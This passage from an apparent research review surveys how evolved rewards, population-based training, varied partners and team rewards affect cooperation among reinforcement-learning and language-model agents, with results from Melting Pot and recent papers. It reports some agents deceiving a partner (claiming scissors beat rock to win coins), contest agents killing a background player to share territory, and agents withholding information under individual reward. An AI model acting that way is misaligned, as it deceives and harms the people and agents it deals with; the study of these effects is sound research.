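The token-pushing robots had so few connection weights that an evolutionary algorithm could set them all. With larger networks, researchers can train the weights with reinforcement learning and evolve a few other numbers, such as how fast an agent learns or how much reward it gets for each event. Selection then acts on what an agent finds rewarding, and the agent learns how to behave from those rewards.

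### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to tune a network's settings while the network learns. It starts with a population of networks that have random weights and different settings, such as learning rates. Each network then goes through the same cycle many times:

1. The network trains for a while by gradient descent with its current settings.
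2. The algorithm measures its performance on the score the designer cares about.
3. If the network has trained long enough since its last change, the algorithm compares it with another member of the population. If the other one is better, the network takes over that member's weights and settings.
4. The algorithm changes the copied settings slightly at random, and training continues.

The copy inherits everything the better network has learned, whereas animals do not pass on learned behaviour in their genes.

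The score used to decide which network copies which can differ from the quantity the networks learn from. In a toy example, the score is 1.2 − (x² + y²), and two learners start at x = y = 0.9. One learns only to shrink x and the other only to shrink y, so neither can score above about 0.4 alone. But if the second learner copies the first after x reaches zero and then keeps shrinking y, it reaches the maximum score of 1.2.

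The method is greedy, because it copies whichever network scores best now, even if another would have done better later. A setting can also spread just because it belonged to a network with good weights.

### Fast learning and slow evolution

An agent may learn from its rewards in every episode, but evolution changes the rule that sets those rewards only when the algorithm copies and mutates it. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) compares this nesting of learning within evolution with biology. Natural selection may favour innate behaviour if the environment stays constant, and learning if conditions differ between generations but change slowly within each one. An evolved reward combines the two, since the agent cannot change what it finds rewarding but can learn how to get it.

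Whether an evolved reward leads to cooperation depends on the score used for selection. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) evolved rewards for three goals in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. There were eight possible reward functions, each giving 0 or 1 for each of three ball positions (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle). After every million training steps, the algorithm dropped the worst function for each goal and added new ones.

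When the goal was to win, the surviving reward function rewarded the agent only for getting the ball past its opponent. When the goal was a long rally, which the researchers called cooperation, the surviving function also rewarded the agent while the ball was in play. The agent didn't have to sacrifice anything to cooperate in this game. When the goal was to lose, the surviving function gave no reward, because an agent that learns nothing loses anyway.

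Evolution can also act on how agents learn rather than on their rewards. Mintz and Fu combined their public goods game with a genetic algorithm that set learning parameters, including how much the agents explored. Depending on the payoffs, exploration rose, fell or settled at an intermediate level as the agents evolved, and the effect on contributions also varied.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag. In this video game, two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents that learned only from winning and losing made no progress, because they received a single number for thousands of actions.

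Each agent had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent (which sends the opponent back to base) and seeing a teammate capture the flag. Agents learned from these rewards, and population-based training adjusted the tables. From time to time, the algorithm estimated how often two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. If the estimate reached 70 percent, the losing agent copied the better one's network and table, and each copied value had a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent.

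Each training match used four different agents, so this was not selection among clonal teams. The algorithm rated each agent from the match results, assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. An agent therefore improved its rating by helping a variety of partners to win. Because the ratings came from many matches, a poor agent was less likely to spread by being lucky in its partners than a poor robot was in Waibel and colleagues' mixed teams.

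Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base.

Two versions of the system differed only in whether the rewards evolved or stayed at the game's standard points. In a variant without opponents, pairs with standard points scored 14 flags per match and pairs with evolved rewards scored 23. The full system, which also had a more elaborate network, scored 37. In the main game, it won more often than strong human players.

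However, a positive reward for a teammate's success did not have to evolve. The designers chose the sign of every reward at the start, and a change of 20 percent cannot turn a reward into a penalty. Teammates also had no conflict of interest in the score used for selection, since a team wins or loses together.

### Evolved rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup and Harvest, by contrast, an agent that helps the group can fall behind the others. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents in these games and drew five for each episode. Each agent learned from its own reward plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from the recent rewards of all five players. The reward from an apple lost half its influence on this calculation in about 27 steps.

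The reward network had two hidden units and 14 weights. Evolution set these weights, and gradient descent never changed them. Fitness counted only apples and fines, averaged over roughly the last thousand episodes, so a reward network could not raise its fitness simply by producing more internal reward.

Some agents had no reward network. Others each had their own, which the algorithm selected based on that agent's return. In another version, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, which came from a separate population and was selected based on the group's total return. Each player still had its own policy network, selected individually.

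Wang and colleagues grouped agents either at random or by assortative matching, which ranks agents by recent cooperation and puts those of similar rank together. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by how long they had cleaned in their last episode. In Harvest, they ranked agents as more cooperative the less they earned relative to their group, so an agent that was bad at finding apples could rank as high as one that held back.

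| Reward network | Matching | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Near 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | Near 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent, selected on own return | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent, selected on own return | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Common to all five, selected on group return | Random | Very high | Very high |

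In Harvest, a group gets a total of 400 when everyone eats as fast as possible. Under random matching, individually owned networks evolved to be mostly selfish. When a network makes its agent clean the river, the cleaning produces apples for four other agents. Those agents usually carry different networks, which compete with the cleaner's network for a place in the next generation.

Under assortative matching, agents that clean meet others that clean. This did not help agents without a reward network, probably because cleaning brings an agent better partners only in the next episode, while agents learn from rewards within the current one. Learning therefore keeps pushing them away from cleaning. But learning cannot change an evolved reward network, so a motive to clean can last long enough for selection to favour it.

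Groups with a common network did as well as those with assortative matching, and as well as agents with the hand-designed envy and guilt terms of Hughes and colleagues. In Harvest, the groups with a common network divided the apples very equally and fined each other less than groups in which each agent had its own network. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that used the players' predicted future rewards instead of their recent ones. With a common network, this version did better than having no network, but it was less stable and generally earned less, probably because the predictions are little use until the agents learn to make them.

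### What the networks rewarded

In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units ended up with an output weight close to zero, so the network's output depended almost entirely on the other unit. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple preference, in which an agent finds it rewarding when others receive rewards. A form of prosocial reward thus evolved without a designer choosing the weight.

In Harvest, both units had large output weights with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents needed a more complex preference to keep one another from eating too many apples. Two units of opposite sign can, for instance, produce the internal reward

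S − 2 × max(S − 3, 0)

where S is the group's recent total. This is highest when S is 3 and falls to zero when S is 6, so it favours steady eating over a rush. The numbers here are invented, and Wang and colleagues based their own interpretation on the final weights without testing it separately.

The weights on individual players' rewards were positive but otherwise arbitrary. When players are matched at random, there is no reason for a network to treat one co-player differently from another.

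### Group fitness or a common network

Wang and colleagues conclude that sharing an internal reward function, evolved on the group's return, was enough for the players to cooperate. But the successful groups with a shared reward network differed from the unsuccessful groups in three ways. The algorithm scored their networks on the group's return, all five players had the same network, and the networks evolved separately from the policies.

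Suppose five players share a network, but the algorithm scores it on the return of one player chosen at random. On average, that return is a fifth of the group's total, so selection would favour the same networks as under group fitness, but with more noise. If the algorithm added up the returns of all five players, the score would equal the group's return. So once players share a network, group fitness does little except reduce noise. For the same reason, the level of selection made no difference to clonal teams of robots.

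A more informative run would randomly match five players with different networks and score each network on the group's return. Group selection should favour helping here too, though noise from the other four networks could slow evolution. If these groups did as well as those with a common network, the players would not need to be alike. If they failed, the experimenter could repeat the run with more episodes per generation to see whether noise was the cause.

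A further run could draw different networks from a separate population and score each one on its own agent's return. This would show whether evolving reward networks separately from policies matters. The experiment included neither run, so it shows that the full method works but not which part is necessary.

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier cite the experiment as an application of assortative matching and group selection. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about calling it group selection. They say their model is not the prototypical case of multilevel selection, because the policy networks constantly switch from one reward network to another. In the standard case, individuals belong to a group for a time and share its success or failure. In this model, a group lasts for one episode, and reward networks reproduce based on the group's success.

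Wang and colleagues compare this to bacteria picking up plasmids, small pieces of DNA, from their surroundings. They also compare the common network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of how well the individuals who follow it do. In their experiment, though, every agent knew the others' rewards exactly, which people who follow a norm rarely do.

### Likeness without group selection

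Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put likeness directly into the reward, with no selection between groups. Each agent has a genotype, which is a short string of numbers, and learns from

own payoff + h × partner's payoff

where h is the fraction of positions at which the two genotypes match. Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants, and had them play prisoner's dilemmas. Agents could recognise a partner but not see its genotype. They learned to cooperate with partners for which h was greater than c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit. Without the second term in the reward, they all defected.

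Because the threshold follows from the reward formula, the result shows that simple learners can find it, but not that evolution would produce such a reward. The threshold also agrees with Hamilton's rule less closely than it appears to. Two random strings with two variants per gene match at half their positions on average, so h averages 0.5 in this population, while the average relatedness is 0. When b is more than twice c, an agent helps even a partner of only average similarity, which Hamilton's rule would not favour.

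In a second experiment, agents could not recognise their partners, so they had to treat them all alike. They played on a network of eight communities, each with a single genotype. Cooperation was higher when the reward included the genetic term, and also when fewer of the links ran between communities.

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents evolve in a continuous simulation without separate episodes. Selection itself led them to feed their kin, to their own detriment.

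### Evolving written rules

Since 2024, researchers have also applied selection to language-model agents, whose behaviour can change with a few lines of text. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved a constitution, a list of written rules shared by six agents. The agents formed two teams of three that gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least, which gave even teammates a reason to harm one another.

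A language model revised the rules over 30 rounds, and the algorithm selected constitutions on a score for the whole society:

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

The best evolved constitution scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, and rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. The evolved rules were concrete. The first, for example, told agents to deposit needed materials immediately. Messages made up 1 percent of actions under the evolved rules, compared with 62 percent under the helpful, harmless and honest rules.

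The gain is mainly in coordination. Agents with the helpful, harmless and honest rules already had no conflict and the same survival rate, so they scored lower only because they were less productive, talking when they could have been working. The experiment has the same ambiguity as the common reward network, since all six agents followed the same rules and the algorithm scored those rules on the group's success.

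Evolution does not always add much to instructions written in advance. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a model wrote instructions for its own group, either from the task's rules alone or by evolving the instructions over four generations. Both methods produced instructions that described the same central hub. Evolution helped more where the task's rules left a choice, such as how to work within a limited budget.

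*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses a language model to search for programs that play social dilemmas. The designer can vary the measure of group welfare, and different measures led to qualitatively different kinds of cooperation.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved rules with rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves. In its public goods game, six agents received 10 tokens per round, and the fund multiplied contributions by 1.5. An agent could also spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Under the evolved rules, agents had to contribute everything, announce that they would, and punish anyone who had contributed less. The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing these rules. The table gives the society's score, using the same formula as before.

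| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier is 0.75, every token paid into the fund loses a quarter of its value, so the group does best if nobody contributes. The evolved rules still made agents contribute, and went from performing best to performing worst. Agents that voted could see the current multiplier and adapt their rules to it.

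Niranjani and colleagues stress that evolution produced costly punishment, while agents in 30 runs with voting never proposed it. But only ten of those runs used the public goods game, and the voters did propose a 5 percent penalty for low contributions. The model that revised the evolved rules also had a strong hint, because its instructions stated that full contribution was best for the group and listed punishment as an available action.

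Other experiments select individual agents instead of rules for a group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), less successful users imitate the models and attitudes of more successful ones. The paper notes that when each agent plays only a few games, its score depends partly on luck in its partners, and describes this luck as the signal that multilevel selection acts on. In random groups, however, such luck does not by itself favour cooperation.

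*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the better half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Selection may not have caused the rise, because a model that tends to write more generous strategies each time would produce the same result. The market experiment therefore includes a neutral condition without selection, where any change must have another cause, such as the way the model rewrites its instructions.

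## Tests with unfamiliar partners

Nearly all the experiments so far tested agents with the partners they had trained with, or with others from the same population. These tests do not show whether the agents would cooperate with anyone, only with partners that cooperate in return, or only with partners whose habits they know.

### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests to separate these possibilities. The first version of Melting Pot has 21 games for two to sixteen players, including Clean Up and several versions of Commons Harvest. Designers may train agents in a game however they like. The researchers then test the agents in the same game with background players they have never met. Each of the roughly 85 test scenarios combines a game with a set of background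 players. The agents already know the map and the rules, so the test mainly measures how they deal with strangers.

In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few visitors. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to fit in with local habits. Another test, universalization, has no background players. The researchers give every player a copy of one trained policy, which exposes groups that depend on fixed roles. If one agent always cleans and another always eats, a group of copies of the eater will have no apples.

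The background players also learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded them for particular events, such as cleaning, and sometimes used short scripts to switch between the resulting behaviours. One background player in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

The main score is the average return of the tested agents. It excludes the background players' returns, which the researchers measured separately.

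### Individual reward and the group average

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with the algorithms A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They used each algorithm with individual reward and, except in purely competitive games, also with the group's average reward. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The researchers scaled the test scores in each scenario so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1.

Agents trained with the group reward did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, for example, those using A3C or OPRE scored about as well in training as agents with individual reward, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. The same happened in a game where two players must agree on one of two options but prefer different ones. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had met only cooperative partners, so they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

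In Clean Up, only agents with the group reward did significantly better than random play. Agents with individual reward had little reason to clean, so they probably had little practice at harvesting or working alongside cleaners and could not make good use of an unfamiliar partner's help.

Background players usually earned more with partners trained on the group reward, as expected, since these partners had learned to raise other players' rewards. The exceptions were games about cooking and chemistry, where agents trained on the group reward had learned too little to be useful, possibly because of lazy agents. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, background players earned far more with group-reward partners, but their rewards were slightly less equal, probably because not all of them found a cooperator to exploit.

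An agent gets no credit for this help in the main score. If an agent in visitor mode gives up 1 point so that a stranger gains 3, its score falls by 1. Part of the disadvantage of group reward may therefore come from how the test is scored.

### Helping, reciprocity and habit

Three kinds of policy can look the same in training and behave differently with strangers:

| Policy | With familiar cooperators | With strangers who cooperate differently | With defectors |
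|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional helping | Cooperates | Tries to help | Keeps helping |
| Conditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates once it recognises their cooperation | Stops cooperating |
| Habit fitted to familiar partners | Cooperates | May fail to coordinate | Has not learned what to do |

An agent can be exploited because of its habits or its reward, and the payoffs can help show which. In Melting Pot's Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter gets 2 whatever its partner does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If the partner is certain to hunt hares, the pair gets a total of 2 when the agent hunts stags and 4 when it hunts hares. Even an agent rewarded only with the group's average should therefore hunt hares. If it keeps hunting stags, it has a habit that training never corrected, and practice with hare hunters could help.

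In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a defector gives the pair a total of 4, while defecting gives it only 2. An agent rewarded for the pair's total should therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects. More training with such partners would reinforce this behavior, so a designer who wants to prevent it has to change the reward. If the partner can adapt, however, the agent might gain by punishing defection.

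### Training with uncertain partners

Bowen Baker of OpenAI argued that purely prosocial training is unsafe for agents that will meet uncooperative people or machines, because they would never have seen defection before. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, proposed changing how much the agents care about one another in every episode. The method has three steps:

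1. Divide the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain only one agent.
2. Within each group, draw random weights that set how much each agent's reward depends on its own result and on the others' results.
3. Show each agent a noisy version of all these weights, and tell it how noisy its information is.

After training, Baker tested the agents with no shared reward and no noise, so they were playing the original game for themselves.

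In Baker's repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. An agent therefore gains by cooperating in a single round if it values its partner's reward at more than half its own. Under Baker's rules, about three in eight agents do so when there are two agents. The rest gain by defecting, unless cooperating now will bring them cooperation later. An agent meets both kinds of partner in training and has to watch what its partner does, because it cannot be sure which kind it has.

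Selfish agents learned to defect. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with copies of themselves, but defected more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. When agents instead shared rewards equally within teams and knew exactly who their teammates were, they never learned to reciprocate, because they could tell from the start whom to help. Baker also found that reciprocity depended on agents having different information and on training against earlier versions of their policies.

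In a three-player version, one agent watched the other two play, then played one of them. It defected more often if that player had always defected, even though it had never played that player before. Tracking reputations over a longer period was harder, and agents learned to do it only when they often practised against earlier versions of the agents.

The method also led to cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest. In another game, three agents competed for food that could keep only two of them alive. In some settings, one agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance and excluded it. Agents that learn to choose partners can therefore also learn to exclude others. Baker tested only small groups, and the alliances in this game did worse than teams the designer had fixed in advance.

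Agents can also learn conditional cooperation from individual reward alone if their training partners are varied enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma repeated 100 times. Each agent played half of its episodes with another learner and half with a fixed strategy that had a randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not given information about which kind of partner they had. The learners came to cooperate with one another, but they defected if they trained only with other learners or if they were given their partner's identity.

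Weis and colleagues traced the cause of the cooperation in separate experiments. Practice with varied partners taught agents to work out a partner's strategy and adapt to it within an episode. A new learner could then exploit such an agent by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms, so responding to partners does not by itself protect an agent from exploitation. When two learners that had acquired this skill played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The result is limited to a game in which random strategies are easy to generate. In Cleanup, random movement would produce few useful partners.

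Varied partners also helped in Melting Pot. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, trained an agent with a pool of different partner policies and gave it several components for predicting and adapting to others' behavior. Without the pool, its test score fell from 14.6 to 7.9 in Stag Hunt and from 12.3 to 10.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger fall in Stag Hunt fits the idea that practice matters most there. But removing the component that adjusts the agent's network to its partners lowered both scores even further, so the agent's performance did not depend on varied partners alone.

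### When to stop helping

A designer can also build in a rule for when to stop cooperating. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) trained a helpful agent that never sees its partner's reward. The agent estimates how well its partner is doing by evaluating the partner's situation as if it were its own, then adds that estimate to the value of its own actions. Against a selfish learner in the prisoner's dilemma, this agent received a reward of 0.7 per round, while its partner received 3.7.

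Morri and colleagues then added a second policy that tries to lower the partner's reward. The agent adds up how much reward it loses when its partner doesn't cooperate. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperating. With this rule, the pair together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, while two selfish learners earned 2. The partner was still learning, so it had time to discover that defection led to punishment. A partner that never changes its policy, or that the agent meets only briefly, might not respond.

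Punishment was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Two selfish learners earned a total of 14, a selfish learner with the punishing agent earned 16, and one with the unconditional helper earned 18. Agents in this game punish by temporarily disabling their partner, which also stops it from cleaning. The results varied so much across the five runs that the order is uncertain, but there was no sign that unconditional help was a disadvantage.

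### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in four of the games, including Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers tested entries from 23 teams in 51 scenarios with unfamiliar background players. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game, including a way to tell its own agents from background players. High-scoring entries often left the background players with low returns, especially entries with hand-written rules. In one recording, two agents from the same entry killed the only background player and then shared the territory. The ranking counted only each entry's own agents, so it rewarded agents from the same entry for cooperating with each other at the background players' expense.

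One team trained its agents on the sum of their rewards and used value decomposition to assign credit. The agents developed bad habits in the harvesting and cleaning games when they had no competitors, so the team added background players that collected apples. This again suggests that agents with a shared reward need practice with partners that do not share it.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed the contest to find out which skills the scores reflected. They used labels showing whether a scenario required skills such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. They estimated how well each entry met each requirement and how well it did in scenarios that had none. The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios without these requirements. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Some of these skills were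 needed in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for individual skills are rough.

### The ranking since 2021

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison of rewards with more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Agents with the group reward again did worse overall and were still the only ones to do significantly better than random play in Clean Up. But they also did best in Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest, so their lower average must come from other games.

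The improvement in Stag Hunt weakens the original evidence that group reward makes agents exploitable there. The researchers had changed the scenarios, the training settings and parts of the algorithms, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. A version of A3C, renamed ACB, also moved from last place to first among the algorithms, probably because it now had a component that adjusts for differences in reward size.

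Agents can also be exploited and still earn more than a population of defectors. Suppose that three-quarters of an agent's partners in the prisoner's dilemma come from its own population and the rest always defect. If agents that always cooperate earn 3 from each other and 0 from defectors, they average 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 per game, while a population of defectors earns 1. The cooperators do better as long as more than a third of their partners also cooperate, which is much more likely when they are residents than when they are visitors.

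Averages of scaled scores across games can also be misleading. In a coin-collecting game, none of the trained agents learned to cooperate, but all of them got high scaled scores because random play did so badly.

The overall ranking from 2021 therefore held in the 2022 comparison, but it predicts results in social dilemmas poorly, because group reward often did better there. Later work has mostly compared ways of adapting to partners rather than individual and group reward. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, tests one such method in a Melting Pot game and two others. The contest has since switched to language-model agents, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests whether these agents can find opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners.

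## Language-model agents trained on team rewards

Language models learn habits of cooperation from human writing. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three models in prisoner's dilemmas without training them on the game. Two kept cooperating only when play was repeated and groups also competed with each other, while the third was more cooperative overall. Reinforcement learning can strengthen or remove such habits, depending on which results it rewards.

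### Individual reward in two-player games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on individual reward in three games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the choices renamed A and B so that the models could not just recall the game from their training data. In another, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

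The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, two agents divide ten coins, and each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each agent sends one message and then claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both agents then see the hands and the claims, so either can punish a greedy partner in the next round.

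Every model became greedy in every game, though all of them had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other their hands honestly and then both claimed everything. Each got five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand had claimed nothing, the average would have been 50. That agent would lose 5 by conceding and its partner would gain 50, so conceding would be worthwhile even in a single round if the agent gave its partner's reward a weight of just over 0.1.

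Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both rewards (a weight of 1) and with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named on the left.

| Agent trained on | Partner trained on individual reward | Partner trained on summed reward | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
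| Summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Agents trained on the summed reward scored almost as high as possible with each other, but greedy partners exploited them. More training with greedy partners would probably not have helped. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a greedy agent and a cooperator earn more in total (68.1) than two greedy agents (55), so the summed reward would still favor cooperating.

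Advantage Alignment teaches agents to return favours. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average in comparable games. The method gives agent 1's action at step t a credit of

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × (discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages and β sets the weight of the second term. If agent 1 has been doing well, it gets extra credit for actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, it gets extra credit for actions that hurt its partner. The learner needs to know the partner's advantages during training, but not afterwards.

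The resulting agents lost only slightly to greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on individual reward against a fixed copy of one of these agents, it learned to cooperate. A new agent trained against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, learned to cheat. It sometimes stated that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and claimed fewer coins.

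Advantage Alignment was not fully reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended with greedy agents, and all three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down. The experiments also had only two players, who can punish each other directly. In a larger group, punishing one free-rider may hurt everyone else.

### Comparing whole teams

When several language models work on one problem, each may write thousands of tokens before the team gets a single score. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, do not try to work out which agent or message deserved the credit. They have eight teams attempt the same problem independently and compare the teams. The team-relative advantage of team g is

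A_g = (R_g − average reward of the eight teams) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learner gives this number to every token that any member of the team wrote, including private reasoning and messages. It does not train an agent on text that it only received.

Suppose one of eight teams succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven get 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so every token from the successful team gets an advantage of +2.65 and every other token gets −0.38. An idle agent on the successful team gets the same credit as the agent that solved the problem. But if idleness makes failure more likely, it will be more common in the teams with negative advantages, and training will discourage it. If idleness is equally common in successful and failed teams, its credit averages to zero.

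The comparison resembles team selection in the evolutionary experiments, except that the algorithm adjusts one network instead of copying the best team. The comparison removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems, but the noise from teammates remains. It provides no information when all eight teams get the same reward. At the start of training on one task, about 3 percent of teams succeeded, so if every problem had been equally hard, at least one of the eight teams would have succeeded on only about 22 percent of problems.

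Jha and colleagues set the team reward at

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent gets the right answer and 0 otherwise. A successful team therefore earns between 0.75 and 1, and more if it writes less. They chose the best result in the team because a sum would make large teams look better merely for being large. An average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue for a consensus.

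### Private numbers

In the first task, each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. The agents are copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They have no assigned roles and don't take turns. An agent can message one teammate or all of them at any time, and it has to use a separate tool to read the messages it receives.

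Jha and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model for 200 updates. The first used shared reward. The second used individual reward, under which an agent succeeded only if its own list was correct. The third trained agents to imitate everything that successful teams had done. The untrained model succeeded on 1.6 percent of test problems.

| Training | Success on test problems |
|---|---|
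| Shared reward | 93% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% |
| Individual reward | 13% |

Sending a number helps only the other agents. Suppose that 32 agents work on a problem in eight teams of four, and only one agent submits the correct list. With individual rewards, that agent's tokens get an advantage of +5.57. All the other agents' tokens get −0.18, including those of the three teammates whose numbers made the answer possible. With a shared reward, the tokens of all four teammates get +2.65. Because all the agents run on the same weights, this example also supports the earlier argument that copies trained on their own rewards get no credit for helping one another.

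With individual rewards, the share of agents that read their messages before sending anything rose to 48 percent, and many never sent their number at all. Three-quarters of late failures involved an agent that had sent no messages. With a shared reward, the share that read first fell from 20 percent to 0.4 percent. In about 80 percent of these teams, every agent ended up sending its number to everyone exactly once. Most of their remaining failures came from agents that had all four numbers but copied one wrongly.

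Late in the individual-reward run, agents that never sent a message got the right answer 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for agents that did, but the silent agents' teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. Jha and colleagues conclude that silence benefits the silent agent and compare the task to a public goods game.

That comparison overstates how much an agent gains by staying silent, because agents were much more likely to stay silent if a teammate's message had interrupted them before they sent anything. These agents had already received at least one number, which gave them a better chance of completing the list. Sending a short message takes little effort, so much of the 3.8-point difference may come from having received information early.

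If silent agents are right more often, though, a policy gradient makes silence more common, whatever the reason. The agents did not need to plan it. Only 1 percent of the silent agents' thoughts mentioned reward or credit, and nearly half included a plan to send their number. The prompt also stated, wrongly, that everyone shared the same reward.

Sparse rewards could also explain part of the failure, since few agents got a correct list early in training. But under both rewards, agents could learn only from problems on which someone had succeeded. Agents with individual rewards also moved towards reading first, while agents with the shared reward moved away from it. This points to a difference in incentives, not just slower learning with individual rewards.

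Jha and colleagues then tested the trained models in larger teams. With eight agents, the shared-reward model still succeeded about 55 percent of the time, while the other two almost always failed. With twelve agents its lead was 18 percentage points, and with sixteen all three did badly. One reason is that each agent in a larger team needs more numbers, so an error is more likely. If each number has a 95 percent chance of reaching an agent correctly, that agent gets all three missing numbers 86 percent of the time in a team of four, but all fifteen only 46 percent of the time in a team of sixteen.

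### A maze that one agent could solve

In the second task, four agents look for the exit from a maze of 391 rooms, each in its own copy of the maze. The exit is at one of 27 dead ends, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent finds it. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained the model, Qwen3-1.7B, on scripted examples in which explorers announced which branch they were taking and reported branches they had finished. The last row of the table shows results for agents trained alone and tested as four independent explorers.

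| Training | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Shared and individual rewards worked equally well. Jha and colleagues explain that each agent can find the exit alone and benefits from its teammates' reports, so the agents' interests don't conflict.

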